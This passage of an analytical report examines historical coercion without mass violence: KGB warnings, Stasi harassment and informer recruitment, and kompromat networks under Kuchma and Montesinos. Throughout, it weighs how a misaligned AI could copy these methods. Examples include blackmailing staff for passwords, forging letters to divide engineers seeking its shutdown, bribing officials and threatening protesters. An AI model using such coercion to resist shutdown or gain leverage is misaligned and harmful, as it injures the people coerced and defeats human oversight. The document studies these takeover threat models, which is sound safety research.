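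| Warned people later tried | no figure | no figure | 100 | 50 |

On these figures, only about one in 800 people who received a KGB warning later faced trial. The Lithuanian KGB reported similar success. Of the 885 people its officers interviewed over 18 months from January 1973, nine needed a second warning. By the 1970s the KGB was issuing more than 20 warnings for every prosecution.

Nobody outside the KGB could audit these numbers. Harrison points out that even if there were 50 times as many repeat offenders, the reoffending rate would still be far lower than in Western prison systems. With 7,500 trials instead of 150, it would be about 6%. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2024), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, examined 359 documents from the Lithuanian archive and think that officers inventing cases to look busy was not a serious problem there. Senior officers constantly criticised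 their subordinates for failings such as unreliable informers and missed signals, but not for making up surveillance. They also used one informer to check another.

There are better reasons for caution, even if every number is accurate. Counting trials can miss reoffending, because the KGB could respond to a second offence with another warning, a dismissal or nothing. Prosecutions may also have fallen partly because officers now warned people they would once have charged, so the fall alone does not show that warnings prevented crimes. People the KGB warned in late 1974 also had less than a year to reoffend before Andropov wrote.

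The comparison with prisons also favors the KGB somewhat, because the KGB reserved warnings for people who claimed to be loyal and had not offended before, and it imprisoned or exiled committed opponents. Most of the Lithuanians in Nazrullaeva and Harrison's records were young men from ordinary backgrounds. Some had got drunk and talked too much, or had listened to foreign radio and repeated what they heard. Many might never have done it again even without a warning. Nobody compared them with similar people whom the KGB left alone, so the effect of the warning itself remains unknown.

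Still, the warnings probably had some effect, because the KGB was asking for something easy and the subjects had strong reasons to agree. Harrison also expects an effect on people whom the KGB never called in. Between 1967 and 1974, fewer than one Lithuanian in a thousand received a warning. The rest saw only that a colleague who used to complain had stopped, which made opposition look rarer than it was. The same process occurs in Havel's story of the greengrocer.

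### What people were afraid of

On one reading, the KGB's warning chats replaced force. Officers beat nobody during a chat, and one officer could deal with several people in the time it took to prepare one trial. Grinnell College's *Cohn Wins Grant to Study KGB's 'Prophylactic Chats'* (2023) quotes the historian Edward Cohn, who at first thought the difference between a chat and an interrogation was negligible but came to see significant differences, though both could be very intimidating. The chats also spared the KGB the expense of arresting minor offenders, some of them teenagers or younger.

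The warnings may instead have worked only because people remembered the terror and knew that the KGB could still arrest them. Cohn (2017), in *Coercion, Reeducation, and the Prophylactic Chat*, describes officers explicitly telling people that they would go to jail if they broke the law again. In his account, profilaktika combined the old coercion and surveillance with a real, ideologically inspired effort to re-educate people, so he does not regard it as straightforward liberalisation.

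People certainly remembered the earlier violence. *Watching, Listening and Learning* (Hornsby 2025) cites an estimate that the Soviet authorities arrested, killed or exiled about 270,000 people while pacifying Lithuania after the war, equivalent to about one in twelve of its 1970 population. Harrison says fear was the main reason the talks worked, and writes that the KGB's predecessor had executed millions. The archival count is much lower, at 786,098 death sentences for political and state crimes between 1930 and 1953. But someone facing three officers in 1978 is unlikely to have known that count, and would have been just as frightened by an exaggerated memory of the killings.

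Some of the secrets the KGB could use against people came from the state's own earlier use of force. *Kompromat*, Russian for compromising material, is information whose release would harm the person it concerns. According to kgbdocuments.eu's *Measures of social and psychological effect (prevention, compromising, propaganda)*, the KGB looked for it in people's pasts and counted an earlier deportation or prison sentence as compromising. The state could therefore deport a family in 1949 and use the deportation against them twenty years later.

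But memory of Stalin's terror can't be the whole explanation. Most of the people warned after the 1972 riots in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas were under 25, so they were small children or not yet born when Stalin died. They knew about the terror from their parents, but their own fear probably had more to do with what the KGB could do to them at the time.

It could do a great deal without a trial. Nazrullaeva and Harrison attribute the credibility of its threats to its reputation and its privileged access to the courts, but also to its influence over people's landlords, employers, teachers and doctors. A student could lose a university place and an engineer could lose a promotion. This is close to what an AI with control over livelihoods would threaten, and it probably did much of the daily work of keeping people quiet. (Czechoslovakia's government later dismissed people for their politics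 in large numbers, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, harassed some of its targets without revealing itself.)

The KGB had this influence because one state owned or supervised nearly everything. Nazrullaeva and Harrison write that wherever Moscow took control, it sealed the borders, registered the population, recruited informers, and monopolised housing and business. An engineer who lost his post couldn't join a private firm or move to Sweden. Private employers in an ordinary economy don't form such a monopoly, and the Soviet government had used a great deal of violence to create one.

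The KGB also seemed to know more than it did. Hornsby counts 2,904 agents in Lithuania in 1959, about one for every thousand people, and not all of them worked on political cases. Ten years later the Kaunas polytechnic had 20 agents among 8,000 students and nearly 1,200 staff. Most jokes there must have gone unreported, but a student whom the KGB confronted with his own words could not know that he had been unlucky. An AI could gather far more information and would need to bluff less, which would make p higher than it ever was for the KGB.

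Warnings could not stop the Kaunas riots of May 1972. A student named Romas Kalanta had burned himself to death in front of the city's musical theatre, and the KGB's attempt to head off demonstrations at his funeral made people angrier. Between 3,000 and 3,500 people took to the streets, equal to about one in twelve of the city's 15- to 24-year-olds. Police arrested 400 of them on the first day and beat many on the second. After that, the mass demonstrations stopped.

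According to Harrison, about 40 people received a formal punishment, in most cases 10 to 15 days in the cells without a court hearing. Eight of them stood trial and went to prison for one to three years. The KGB warned most of the others, and many students also lost their places at college. By Soviet standards, this was restrained, as Soviet forces had shot demonstrators in Novocherkassk ten years earlier. But police cleared the streets before officers talked to anyone, and those who received warnings knew about the eight who had gone to prison.

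The warnings replaced force in most individual cases, but the police still had to deal with the crowd. A KGB with equally good files and no power to arrest might have kept Aulas quiet, since he had a career to protect and little to give up by complying, but it is much harder to see how it would have cleared the streets of Kaunas.

The end of the Soviet system doesn't show whether warnings, the likelihood of arrest or censorship had been holding people back, because all three declined together. The KGB issued 15,000 to 16,000 warnings a year until 1985, but only a few hundred in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing controls throughout the country. A mass opposition appeared in Lithuania in 1988 and spread among members of the Communist Party and its youth league, and Lithuania declared independence in 1990. Force was no longer enough to keep control. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed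 more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius, but the Lithuanian government stayed in place.

### Less violent dictatorships

Other dictatorships have also become less violent. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman compared authoritarian leaders who had held office for at least five years, grouping them by the decade in which they took power. Political killings were most common under leaders who took over in the 1980s and much rarer under those who took over in the 2000s, who also tended to hold fewer political prisoners. Guriev and Treisman argue that many recent autocrats survive by convincing the public that they govern well. These autocrats censor or buy off people who know otherwise, and they avoid open violence because it would undermine that impression.

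This is good evidence that an autocrat can rule for years without mass killing. It is weaker evidence for the ambitious version of the claim about AI, because Guriev and Treisman mainly describe persuasion. A voter who supports the president because television has convinced her that he is competent isn't yielding to a threat. Counts of killings and prisoners also leave out background force, such as police scaring people away from a protest without killing anyone.

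These governments have kept their police, and several have gone back to using them openly. They have tended to need the police when large numbers of people refused to obey at once. Russia under Vladimir Putin, one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of the newer kind of rule, also revived the KGB's use of warnings. In 2010 its parliament took up a bill to let the KGB's successor, the FSB, issue binding warnings to people who had not necessarily committed an offence, with a penalty for ignoring them. By 2022, Nazrullaeva and Harrison note, the authorities were again using preventive warnings to intimidate dissenters. That year the police also detained thousands of people at protests against the invasion of Ukraine. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko had been president for 26 years when huge crowds rejected the official result of the 2020 election. His police arrested thousands within days,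 and he stayed in office.

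## The Stasi: covert harassment and the recruitment of informers

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, went further than the KGB in hiding what it did to people. KGB officers gave warnings in person and told people what to stop doing. From the 1970s, the Stasi often attacked its opponents' careers, friendships and marriages without letting them know who was responsible. It called this *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition".

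Much of this needed no violence, and an AI could do some of it, such as forging a letter to ruin a friendship. The Stasi also studied how it recruited informers, including those it blackmailed, so its files contain unusually good evidence on whether people coerced by threats make useful helpers.

### Why the Stasi preferred harassment to trials

In the 1950s East Germany dealt with political opponents mainly through the courts, which convicted them of offences such as inciting a boycott. By the early 1970s its leaders wanted recognition from the West, and political trials had become embarrassing. They signed a treaty with West Germany in 1972 and, in 1975, the Helsinki Accords, which included promises on human rights. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a text from the Brandenburg state office that deals with the dictatorship's legacy, explains that the ruling party intended to continue the persecution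 but make it look less public and less brutal from outside.

Directive 1/76 (*Richtlinie 1/76 zur Bearbeitung Operativer Vorgänge*), issued by the Ministry for State Security (MfS) in 1976, sets out the rules for the new approach. A case typically began with a tip that someone had broken East German law. Officers made inquiries about the person's family, friends and colleagues, then drew up a plan of measures.

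The directive recommended damaging a target's reputation by mixing true, discrediting facts with false claims that were plausible and impossible to refute. Officers could also arrange failures at work and in private life to destroy the target's self-confidence. They tried to make members of opposition groups suspect each other, or had employers send members to work in distant places so that they met less often.

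Officers fitted each plan to the person. They looked for weaknesses such as heavy drinking, a divorce or a secret homosexual relationship, and sent anonymous letters and doctored photographs to relatives. Some broke into flats and moved socks from one drawer to another or reset an alarm clock. A victim who complained about this sounded mad. To divide a group, the Stasi might get one member a flat or a car, so that the others would think he was an informer.

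Most of this was not coercion, which requires a threat and a demand. The targets often didn't know who was hurting them or how to make it stop, so they had no way to comply. In Schelling's terms it was closer to brute force, because the Stasi was disabling people instead of getting them to do something. An AI might use the same methods to break up a team of engineers who wanted to shut it down, but it couldn't get a password out of them this way. Secrecy also weakened the warning to everyone else. If a dissident seems to have lost his job through bad luck, his colleagues don't learn that dissent is dangerous.

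### Jürgen Fuchs in East and West Berlin

The writer Jürgen Fuchs studied psychology in Jena until the university expelled him in 1975 for his writing. In November 1976 the government stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in West Germany. Fuchs joined the protests, and the Stasi arrested him, held him for about nine months and then made him leave for West Berlin.

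In 1977 the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* published his five-part account of the Stasi's psychological methods. The Stasi spread claims that he was paranoid, hoping Western journalists would stop believing him. It also continued to harass him in West Berlin. According to a 1982 Stasi report, callers repeatedly rang his flat at night and said nothing. Officers ordered newspapers and brochures in his name, some chosen to embarrass him, and sent taxis, locksmiths and drain cleaners to his door after dark.

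Fuchs's life therefore allows a rough comparison of what the Stasi could do to one man with and without the power to arrest him. In East Germany he lost his degree, his liberty and finally his home. In West Berlin the harassment disturbed his sleep and took up his time, but he went on publishing and supporting dissidents in the East. An AI with access to a telephone line and a few online shops could do everything described in the 1982 report at almost no cost.

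The comparison is imperfect. A man who had already been in a Stasi prison was probably harder to intimidate than most people. He also couldn't be sure he was safe, since the Stasi had kidnapped opponents from West Berlin in the 1950s. But his case suggests that harassment from a distance is a poor way to silence a determined person who can tell newspapers about it. Another dissident, Wolfgang Templin, also had some success getting Western journalists to report what the Stasi was doing to him.

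Inside East Germany, the Stasi used Zersetzung before, during and after imprisonment, and also instead of it. It also tried to trap opponents into committing ordinary crimes, such as theft or drug offences, so that it could prosecute them without a political trial. It sent minors to Biermann, hoping to bring criminal charges against him. Dissidents who had not yet been imprisoned knew people who had been.

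### The labour involved

By the end the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, according to Gieseke (2022), or roughly one for every 180 East Germans. In 1937 the Gestapo had one officer for every 10,000 Germans. This comparison overstates the gap, because the Stasi's total includes spies working abroad, bodyguards and an armed guards regiment.

The Stasi also had informers, known as unofficial collaborators. There were around 189,000 in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens, and about 620,000 over the whole period from 1950. These figures come from notes that Germany's Stasi archive published with a 1967 dissertation on informers by the Stasi officer Manfred Hempel.

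The Stasi used Zersetzung on far fewer people. The historian Mike Dennis estimates that it opened 4,500 to 5,000 operational cases a year between 1985 and 1988, and some sources put the number of people it persistently harassed at around 5,000. Estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 victims also count torture and other abuses. If 5,000 is about right, the Stasi persistently harassed roughly one East German in 3,300. It used this harassment against active opponents, while other things kept the rest of the population quiet.

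The Stasi needed about three operatives to target one person and four or five to target a group. Whole departments supported them by opening letters, tapping telephones and following people in the street. AI could do much of this with little human labor. It could read every message a target sends, work out which friendship is under strain and write a letter that sounds like the friend. It could also join an online opposition group under several identities and argue with every proposal, as Stasi informers did in person.

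An AI would still need someone on the spot to break into a flat or sabotage a car, and to carry out most of the measures that did lasting damage. The Stasi could call on university administrators, managers, housing offices, the public savings bank and in some cases senior doctors. When it wanted a man to lose his job, it could ask his employer, who had good reason not to look into the matter closely. An AI could send the employer forged evidence of theft. But in a country with independent courts, the employee could challenge the evidence, and another firm could hire him.

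To get around this, an AI would need people inside those institutions to do what it asked. The Stasi's informers are the best-documented example of people doing this for a secret police force.

### Why informers agreed

The MfS's earlier directive, *Richtlinie 1/58* (1958), listed four ways to recruit an informer: political conviction, drawing someone in gradually, compromising material, and material interests. It called conviction the most important because people recruited this way generally worked reliably and willingly. The Stasi never gave up blackmail, though. Felber (1985), a Stasi thesis, notes that the 1979 directive still allowed officers to use compromising material to make someone want to make amends. In practice, an offender could escape punishment by informing.

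The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs reviewed the evidence on informers' motives in a chapter of Litzcke and Schwan's *Nachrichtendienstpsychologie 3* (2005). He found that in the 1950s and 1960s compromising material had been almost as important to recruiters as political conviction. Recruiters later relied less on it and more on material rewards, such as help with a career, a place at university or permission to travel.

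The most detailed numbers come from Hempel, who gave a questionnaire to a sample of informers in the district of Potsdam. He asked them why they had first agreed to cooperate and why they were cooperating at the time of the questionnaire. They could name more than one main motive, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Main motive | When recruited | At the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Saw that society needed it | 60.5% | 78.0% |
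| Moral duty or conscience | 49.1% | 70.4% |
| Practical aims in life | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| Personal advantage | 27.4% | 21.6% |
| Pressure or compulsion | 23.4% | 12.6% |
| Enjoyed the work for its own sake | 11.9% | 25.4% |

These informers were answering their own secret police, so they had every reason to stress duty and leave out fear. Even so, Hempel found that 45% named pressure as a main or secondary motive. Recruiters had used compromising material on only 2.5% of the sample. Hempel estimated that about 95% of the pressure informers described had not come from any actual attempt to pressure them.

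Most of the informers who agreed out of fear had not been threatened. One wrote that he had agreed in order to avoid difficulties, and another that he had agreed without thinking, for fear of what might follow. Hempel put this down to people misjudging the Stasi. Müller-Enbergs also concludes that their fear was usually unfounded, because when a candidate refused, the officer normally closed the file. But candidates couldn't know this. They were talking to an organisation that ran its own prisons, and people who had refused tended to blame the Stasi for whatever later went wrong in their lives.

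This background force required little actual punishment, because the Stasi's reputation made p, the chance of harm after a refusal, look high even when it was close to zero. An AI making its first demands would have no such reputation, so it would have to make its threats openly and carry some of them out. Its targets would then have something to report.

### Whether blackmailed people make good helpers

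Hempel warned his colleagues that pressure and fear do not usually produce lasting obedience, and that informers who acted out of fear were more likely to cause trouble. The Stasi had no moral objection to blackmail, so its preference for other methods is good evidence that blackmail had practical drawbacks. A recruit who believed in socialism would volunteer information his officer hadn't known to ask for, while a frightened one could attend every meeting and report nothing useful, and his officer would find it hard to prove he was holding back.

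The fall in pressure from 23.4% to 12.6% may partly reflect who was surveyed. Hempel surveyed people who were still cooperating. Those who resented the pressure most may have found a way to stop, so they would not have appeared in his sample. Some coerced informers probably did come round in time, because a person who has done something shameful under pressure may find it more comfortable to believe that it was right. Officers also worked hard to befriend their informers.

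Knowing about someone's offence wasn't enough to recruit him, either. Stasi researchers examined the files of people who had refused to cooperate and found that 35% contained no personal information a recruiter could use. In those cases, the officers had known only about the candidate's political reputation and offences, and had guessed his motives from those. The researchers wrote that an offence mattered only if the officer could make the candidate feel how harmful or embarrassing it was. An AI that stole a million people's messages would find plenty of offences, but it would still have to work out which ones each person was afraid to see published. Language models could do this well.

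Pressure was strongest in prisons. In the Stasi's own remand centres there was one informer for every four to seven detainees. According to Müller-Enbergs, in 1987 the Stasi recruited 71% of its cell informers within a month of opening proceedings against them. In the late 1980s it could use 68% of such informers for no more than three months. Much of this turnover was due to releases and amnesties, but 11% refused to continue because they feared for their safety. Other prisoners punished informers severely, and a detainee could fear them more than the Stasi.

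A bank officer blackmailed by an AI would be in a similar position. He would have to weigh the exposure of his secret against what his employer and the police would do if they caught him, and that danger would grow each time he obeyed.

More than half of these cell informers were in custody because they had tried to leave the country secretly or had deserted from the army. The Stasi's best opportunities to apply pressure therefore depended on a guarded border and on conscription. It had much less power over citizens of West Germany, who could break off contact at any time. Müller-Enbergs expected idealism to be strongest among West German agents and pressure to be almost absent. But he also writes that compromising material mattered more to the branch that spied on the West than it did within East Germany.

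American evidence is useful here because foreign intelligence services, like a misaligned AI, have no police in the country where their targets live. PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, has collected the cases of Americans caught spying since 1947. In Katherine Herbig's reports on these cases, most of the spies had volunteered. Many wanted money or felt loyal to another country, and coercion was one of the rarest motives. The collection leaves out spies who were never caught and people who reported a blackmail attempt and never spied. But it probably misses few coerced spies among those it covers, because defendants who had acted under threat would have had good reason to say so in court.

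American intelligence officers had long learned to think of recruitment in terms of money, ideology, coercion and ego. In a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA officer Randy Burkett recommended using six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini instead. These include reciprocity, the feeling that a favour deserves a return, and people's liking for acting consistently with what they have already agreed to do. Burkett argued from psychology and experience and did not compare the output of coerced and willing agents, but he was writing for officers who wanted results, and he came to much the same view as the Stasi.

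One exception is John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. In the mid-1950s the KGB photographed him having sex with men and used the pictures to recruit him. He passed it naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. The KGB had no police in London, but Vassall was afraid of the British police, because sex between men was then a crime in Britain. An AI could likewise threaten to report people to their own governments, and the threat would be backed by police the AI did not control. The KGB also paid Vassall well, so it did not depend on fear alone.

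The evidence on the reliability of coerced agents mostly concerns people who served for years. An intelligence service needs years of honest reports that it can't easily check, and the Stasi's informers typically served for six to ten years or longer. An AI that needs a password can test it within seconds, and what the administrator does the next day may not matter. So the poor reputation of coerced agents does little to weaken the modest version of the claim, in which the AI needs a few acts from a few people. It is a much bigger problem for the ambitious version, in which frightened people would have to staff the whole system and recruit one another, as some members of NXIVM did.

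### Distrust, opposition and 1989

It is hard to say how well Zersetzung worked. The organised opposition stayed small. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 2,500 active members in some 160 groups. It had roughly 75 informers for every activist, although most were watching other people. Suspicion and constant quarrels must have kept some groups from growing. But the government had also been sending its most determined critics to the West for years, which would have kept the numbers down even without harassment.

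The damage to trust is easier to measure. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared areas on either side of administrative borders, where living conditions were similar but the number of informers differed. Comparing regions without this restriction would be misleading, because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that already had problems. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched areas trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, suffered more unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed.

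People who distrust their neighbours are less likely to tell them about a threat, which would help any coercer. But Lichter and colleagues measured the effect of informers in general, not of Zersetzung. Some of the distrust may also date from after 1990, when people could read their files and find out which of their friends had informed on them. And people who distrust each other can still resist their government, as East Germans did in the mass protests of 1989.

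In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Others began to demonstrate. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while armed police and soldiers stood by without shooting. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. Soviet tanks had put down an East German uprising in June 1953, but in 1989 Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks.

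The events of 1989 are difficult to explain by a failure of surveillance, because the Stasi still had its sources. Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, who led two of the new political parties, had both been informers for years. But the demonstrators now had a way out of the country and growing evidence that the government would not open fire. The economy and people's hopes for Gorbachev's reforms had also changed, so the effects of these two developments cannot be isolated.

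The Stasi's methods were also far too slow for a crowd. At three operatives per person, harassing all 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig that night would have taken 210,000 operatives, more than twice the Stasi's entire staff. An AI could write each marcher a personal threat before they got home. The marchers would then have to decide whether to return the following Monday, knowing how many others had marched with them. The actual crowd in Leipzig was larger the next Monday. By December, protesters were occupying Stasi offices to stop officers from destroying the files.

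## Files of compromising material as political leverage: Ukraine, Peru and the FBI

The Stasi kept files mainly on people it wanted to watch or recruit. In Ukraine and Peru around 2000, the men in charge used compromising material against people who already had some power, such as judges, legislators and the owners of television channels. A misaligned AI would want to coerce people like these, because any one of them could do a great deal for it. Both governments also had police and prisons. By contrast, when the FBI tried to blackmail Martin Luther King Jr. over his private life in 1964, it could not arrest him for it.

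### Kuchma and the farm heads

When President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine stood for re-election in 1999, he wanted the heads of the country's collective farms to deliver votes. In a secretly recorded conversation, he told the head of the security service to have a tax official visit each of them. The official was to tell the farm heads how much material the state had on them and that they could be in jail the next day.

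Choy (2020), in *Kompromat*, quotes a similar order to the interior minister, in which Kuchma said the authorities had a case on virtually every farm head. Kuchma also wanted officials whose districts might fall short to be told that they would be out of work after the election, according to The New York Times' *New Tapes Appear With Threats by Ukraine's President*.

In 2001 the political scientist Keith Darden described the system behind these orders as a "blackmail state". Ukraine's leaders let officials and businesspeople break the law, and even encouraged it, while the tax authorities, the interior ministry and the secret police collected evidence of it. When the president needed something from one of these people, somebody reminded them of their file. Those who complied could carry on as before, in some cases after giving the state a share.

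Darden (2008), in *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, added evidence from 132 countries. He found that graft can strengthen a leader's control over officials if the leader decides who may steal and keeps track of it. The stolen money rewards officials for obeying, and those who disobey face prosecution. Political scientists had generally treated bribery and embezzlement as signs that a state was breaking down.

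This gave officials unusually good assurance, since those who obeyed could see that others who did the same were keeping their money and staying out of jail. The recordings also show how closely Kuchma supervised the arrangement. In several, Darden notes, the heads of the tax and security services report to him on people who have taken more than their share or taken without permission.

The threats also had force behind them. Kuchma discusses how the interior minister could use a special police unit to silence opposition media in the regions. A television station he wanted closed went off the air for a time during the 1999 campaign.

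However, the recordings are evidence only of what Kuchma ordered. Nobody has counted how many farm heads received the threat or how many delivered votes because of it. Kuchma won the election, but many farm heads depended on the government in other ways and might have supported him anyway.

### Why a ruler might want people to commit crimes

A ruler whose police can jail anyone could demand money or votes from innocent people, so it is not obvious why he would bother to collect evidence. Choy's model offers an explanation. He assumes that a state needs public acceptance, as well as control of weapons, to make its punishments fully effective. He also assumes that people want criminals punished even when they gain nothing from it.

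His example of the first assumption is the Easter Rising of 1916, when Irish rebels seized the centre of Dublin. Most Irish people initially sided with the British government, which quickly put down the revolt. Then it executed the leaders. Many who had opposed the rebels thought this far too harsh, and support for independence grew.

Suppose a government can take 30 from an innocent shopkeeper before the public objects. If it can prove that he cheated his customers, the public might accept sending him to prison, which he would pay 80 to avoid. The government can then get up to 80 by threatening to reveal the proof, so it may prefer that he keeps cheating. In Choy's model, such a state spends money on police who gather evidence but do little to prevent crime. It tolerates crimes by the rich more readily than crimes by the poor, who can't pay large bribes.

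The model predicts this arrangement where the state is bad at collecting taxes and either very bad or very good at detecting crime. Choy thinks the Soviet Union left its successor states with weak tax collection and strong police. He also cites Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister in the 1970s, who had a "dossier cell" that recorded offences by members of the elite. A later government found that apparently nobody had acted on these offences.

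On this account, compromising material lets a ruler achieve more with the same amount of force. Part of the pressure comes from public disapproval, which an AI could also use by publishing evidence. But in the model, the state's police and courts carry out the punishment that the public approves of.

### How Kuchma lost control

Kuchma himself became a victim of compromising material. In November 2000 the Socialist leader Oleksandr Moroz revealed the secret recordings, which appeared to implicate the president in the disappearance of the journalist Georgiy Gongadze. Mykola Melnychenko, a former presidential bodyguard, said he had made them with a device hidden under a couch. Some people doubted that he had worked alone, because the recordings eventually ran to about 700 hours. The Los Angeles Times article *Controversy Widens Over Ukraine Tapes* quotes Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer, who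 claimed that Ukrainian business magnates had led the operation so they could blackmail Kuchma.

Kuchma stayed in office for another four years. Wilson (2001), in *Ukraine*, remarked that secret tapes had ended Richard Nixon's presidency but spurred Kuchma's team to fight. The scandal also suggested that many of the people who wanted to replace Kuchma had murky pasts of their own. Nixon had faced an independent prosecutor, courts and a Congress that was ready to remove him, while Ukraine's prosecutors answered to Kuchma.

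Kuchma did not fully control either parliament or the constitutional court, according to PONARS Eurasia's *From Presidentialism to Parliamentarianism*. Prosecution could also create a more determined opponent. In 2001 the authorities arrested Yulia Tymoshenko, a former gas executive who had just lost her post as deputy prime minister, on corruption charges. A court released her after about six weeks, and she became one of the leaders of the opposition.

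In November 2004 the election commission declared Kuchma's chosen successor, Viktor Yanukovych, the winner of a presidential election that he had tried to rig. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in the centre of Kyiv. The interior ministry mobilised troops and then called them off. On 3 December the Supreme Court annulled the result, and the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won the repeat vote.

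The files were not much use against the protesters, because few of them had ever been in a position to steal anything worth recording. The files were probably becoming less effective against officials too. Kuchma was about to leave office, so a judge or police commander named in a file had to consider who would control the prosecutors in January. If the opposition won, obeying Kuchma might get the official prosecuted.

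The method remained in use after Kuchma's presidency. Riabchuk (2018), in *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»*, sees it as a response to the paralysis of Soviet institutions once the Communist Party no longer directed them, and thinks it only postponed the necessary reforms. After Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010, the chairman of the Supreme Court decided not to seek another term. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian experts claim this was part of a deal to drop criminal charges involving the chairman's family. In early 2014 Yanukovych too faced mass protests. His police shot dozens of people, and he fled the country.

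### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori (1990–2000). He bribed judges, politicians and the media, made many of them sign receipts, and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the receipts and videotapes to find out what he paid in the regime's last three years.

| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
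|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Television channels | $500,000 for Channel 2, $1.5 million for Channel 4 | over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because there are no figures for 26 of those involved, and they may not all have received monthly payments. But the gap between television and everyone else is too large for this to matter.

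McMillan and Zoido think the channels cost so much partly because Montesinos needed all the widely watched ones. A single popular channel that reported the truth could do him serious harm, however many others he had bought. In Congress and on the Supreme Court, he needed only a majority. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more. Montesinos bought twelve congressmen who switched parties and five more who stayed in theirs as informants. If one asked for too much, he could approach another. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges.

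People who learn something from television also know that many others have learned it. A Peruvian who suspected that the government was corrupt had little reason to protest alone. If she saw proof on a popular channel, she knew that millions of others had seen it too.

### Why the tapes bound both sides

Montesinos filmed himself bribing congressmen. A congressman who had taken cash on camera could not denounce Montesinos without revealing his own crime, and Montesinos could not release the tape without incriminating himself, so each depended on the other's silence. Montesinos could also have used the tapes to bring down President Fujimori, so Fujimori couldn't safely dismiss him.

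Montesinos also had ordinary blackmail material. His agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the recordings to pressure the men they showed. After his arrest, judges gave dozens of these tapes to the Catholic Church to return to the men.

Even so, he went on paying people whom he could have ruined. He needed their active help every day, and it is harder to frighten people into helping than into keeping quiet. Channel 2's contract, for example, required its managers to go through the headlines with him before each broadcast. He also let people haggle, and one congressman who turned down $5,000 a month got $20,000. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left people some profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him. The Stasi similarly preferred informers who had their own reasons to cooperate.

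The government also had harsher means. It could dismiss most judges at will, because Fujimori had moved 73% of the judiciary to provisional posts by 1997. That year Baruch Ivcher's Channel 2 reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents. Ivcher later said he had already refused a $19 million bribe. The interior ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship, so he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. People demonstrated in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government.

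Montesinos said on tape that killing Ivcher would be madness. But he ran death squads, so the people he dealt with had good reason to fear him.

On 14 September 2000 the congressman Fernando Olivera called a press conference at a Lima hotel and played a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. It is still unclear how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and warned them that if he fell, they would fall too. But he had never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It showed the tape repeatedly, and the large channels then broadcast it too. In November Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan. More than 1,400 people eventually faced criminal charges.

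The owners may have decided that too many people already knew about the bribes. While the regime was secure, keeping quiet protected them from exposure. Once it looked likely to fall, investigators would probably find out even if the owners obeyed, so Montesinos had nothing left to promise them. The tapes had kept people in the network, but now they put anyone who was slow to leave it in danger.

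An AI with stolen money could copy the first part of this by paying someone for a small favour and keeping the evidence. If the evidence came out, the AI could not be sent to prison, but people would learn that it was bribing their colleagues and would start looking for others it had bribed.

### The cost of keeping files on subordinates

Leaders have also used compromising material to control their own staff. Stalin kept such material on the men who ran his secret police. In *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, Hübert and Little (2021) ask when holding it makes a subordinate more honest. In their model, a police chief learns whether a group is dangerous and reports to a leader, who decides how harshly to treat the group. The chief wants harsher treatment than the leader does, so he is tempted to exaggerate the danger. The leader later finds out whether the report was true.

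Suppose the right level of harshness is 3 for a group that looks harmless and 7 for one that looks dangerous, and that the chief always wants 3 more than the leader does. If the chief learns that a group is harmless, he wants a 6. An honest report gets him a 3, which is 3 away from what he wants, while a lie gets him a 7, which is only 1 away. The model measures dissatisfaction by the square of the distance, so lying lowers his from 9 to 1, a gain of 8.

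Now suppose the leader has a file on the chief and will release it if he lies. There is also a 10% chance that it leaks even if he is honest. Lying raises the chance of exposure by 90 percentage points, so the chief tells the truth if his loss from exposure would be at least 8.9. But he also has to be willing to take the job. If working together makes him and the leader better off by a total of 2, before counting the risk of a leak, then his loss from exposure can't be more than 20. Above that, the expected loss from an accidental leak is greater than their total gain from working together.

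If the chance of a leak rises to 25%, no file can both keep the chief honest and leave him willing to take the job, because the harm to him from exposure would have to be at least 10.7 for the first and at most 8 for the second. The most damaging secrets are therefore not always the most useful to an employer. This applies only to people who can turn the job down. A blackmailer's victim usually can't refuse, but an AI that needed willing recruits would have the same difficulty as the employer.

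In Hübert and Little's second model, outsiders who know that an organisation keeps compromising files on its members will suspect anyone who joins. That makes people reluctant to join. It also weakens the threat of exposure, because someone everyone already thinks is corrupt has less reputation to lose. The threat works only if the organisation also employs enough people with nothing to hide. An AI whose helpers became known would face the same problem, since the public would assume they all had something to hide.

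Both models assume that the leader will release the file after a lie and loses nothing by doing so, but Montesinos would have lost a great deal.

### Why clean politicians may leave the files closed

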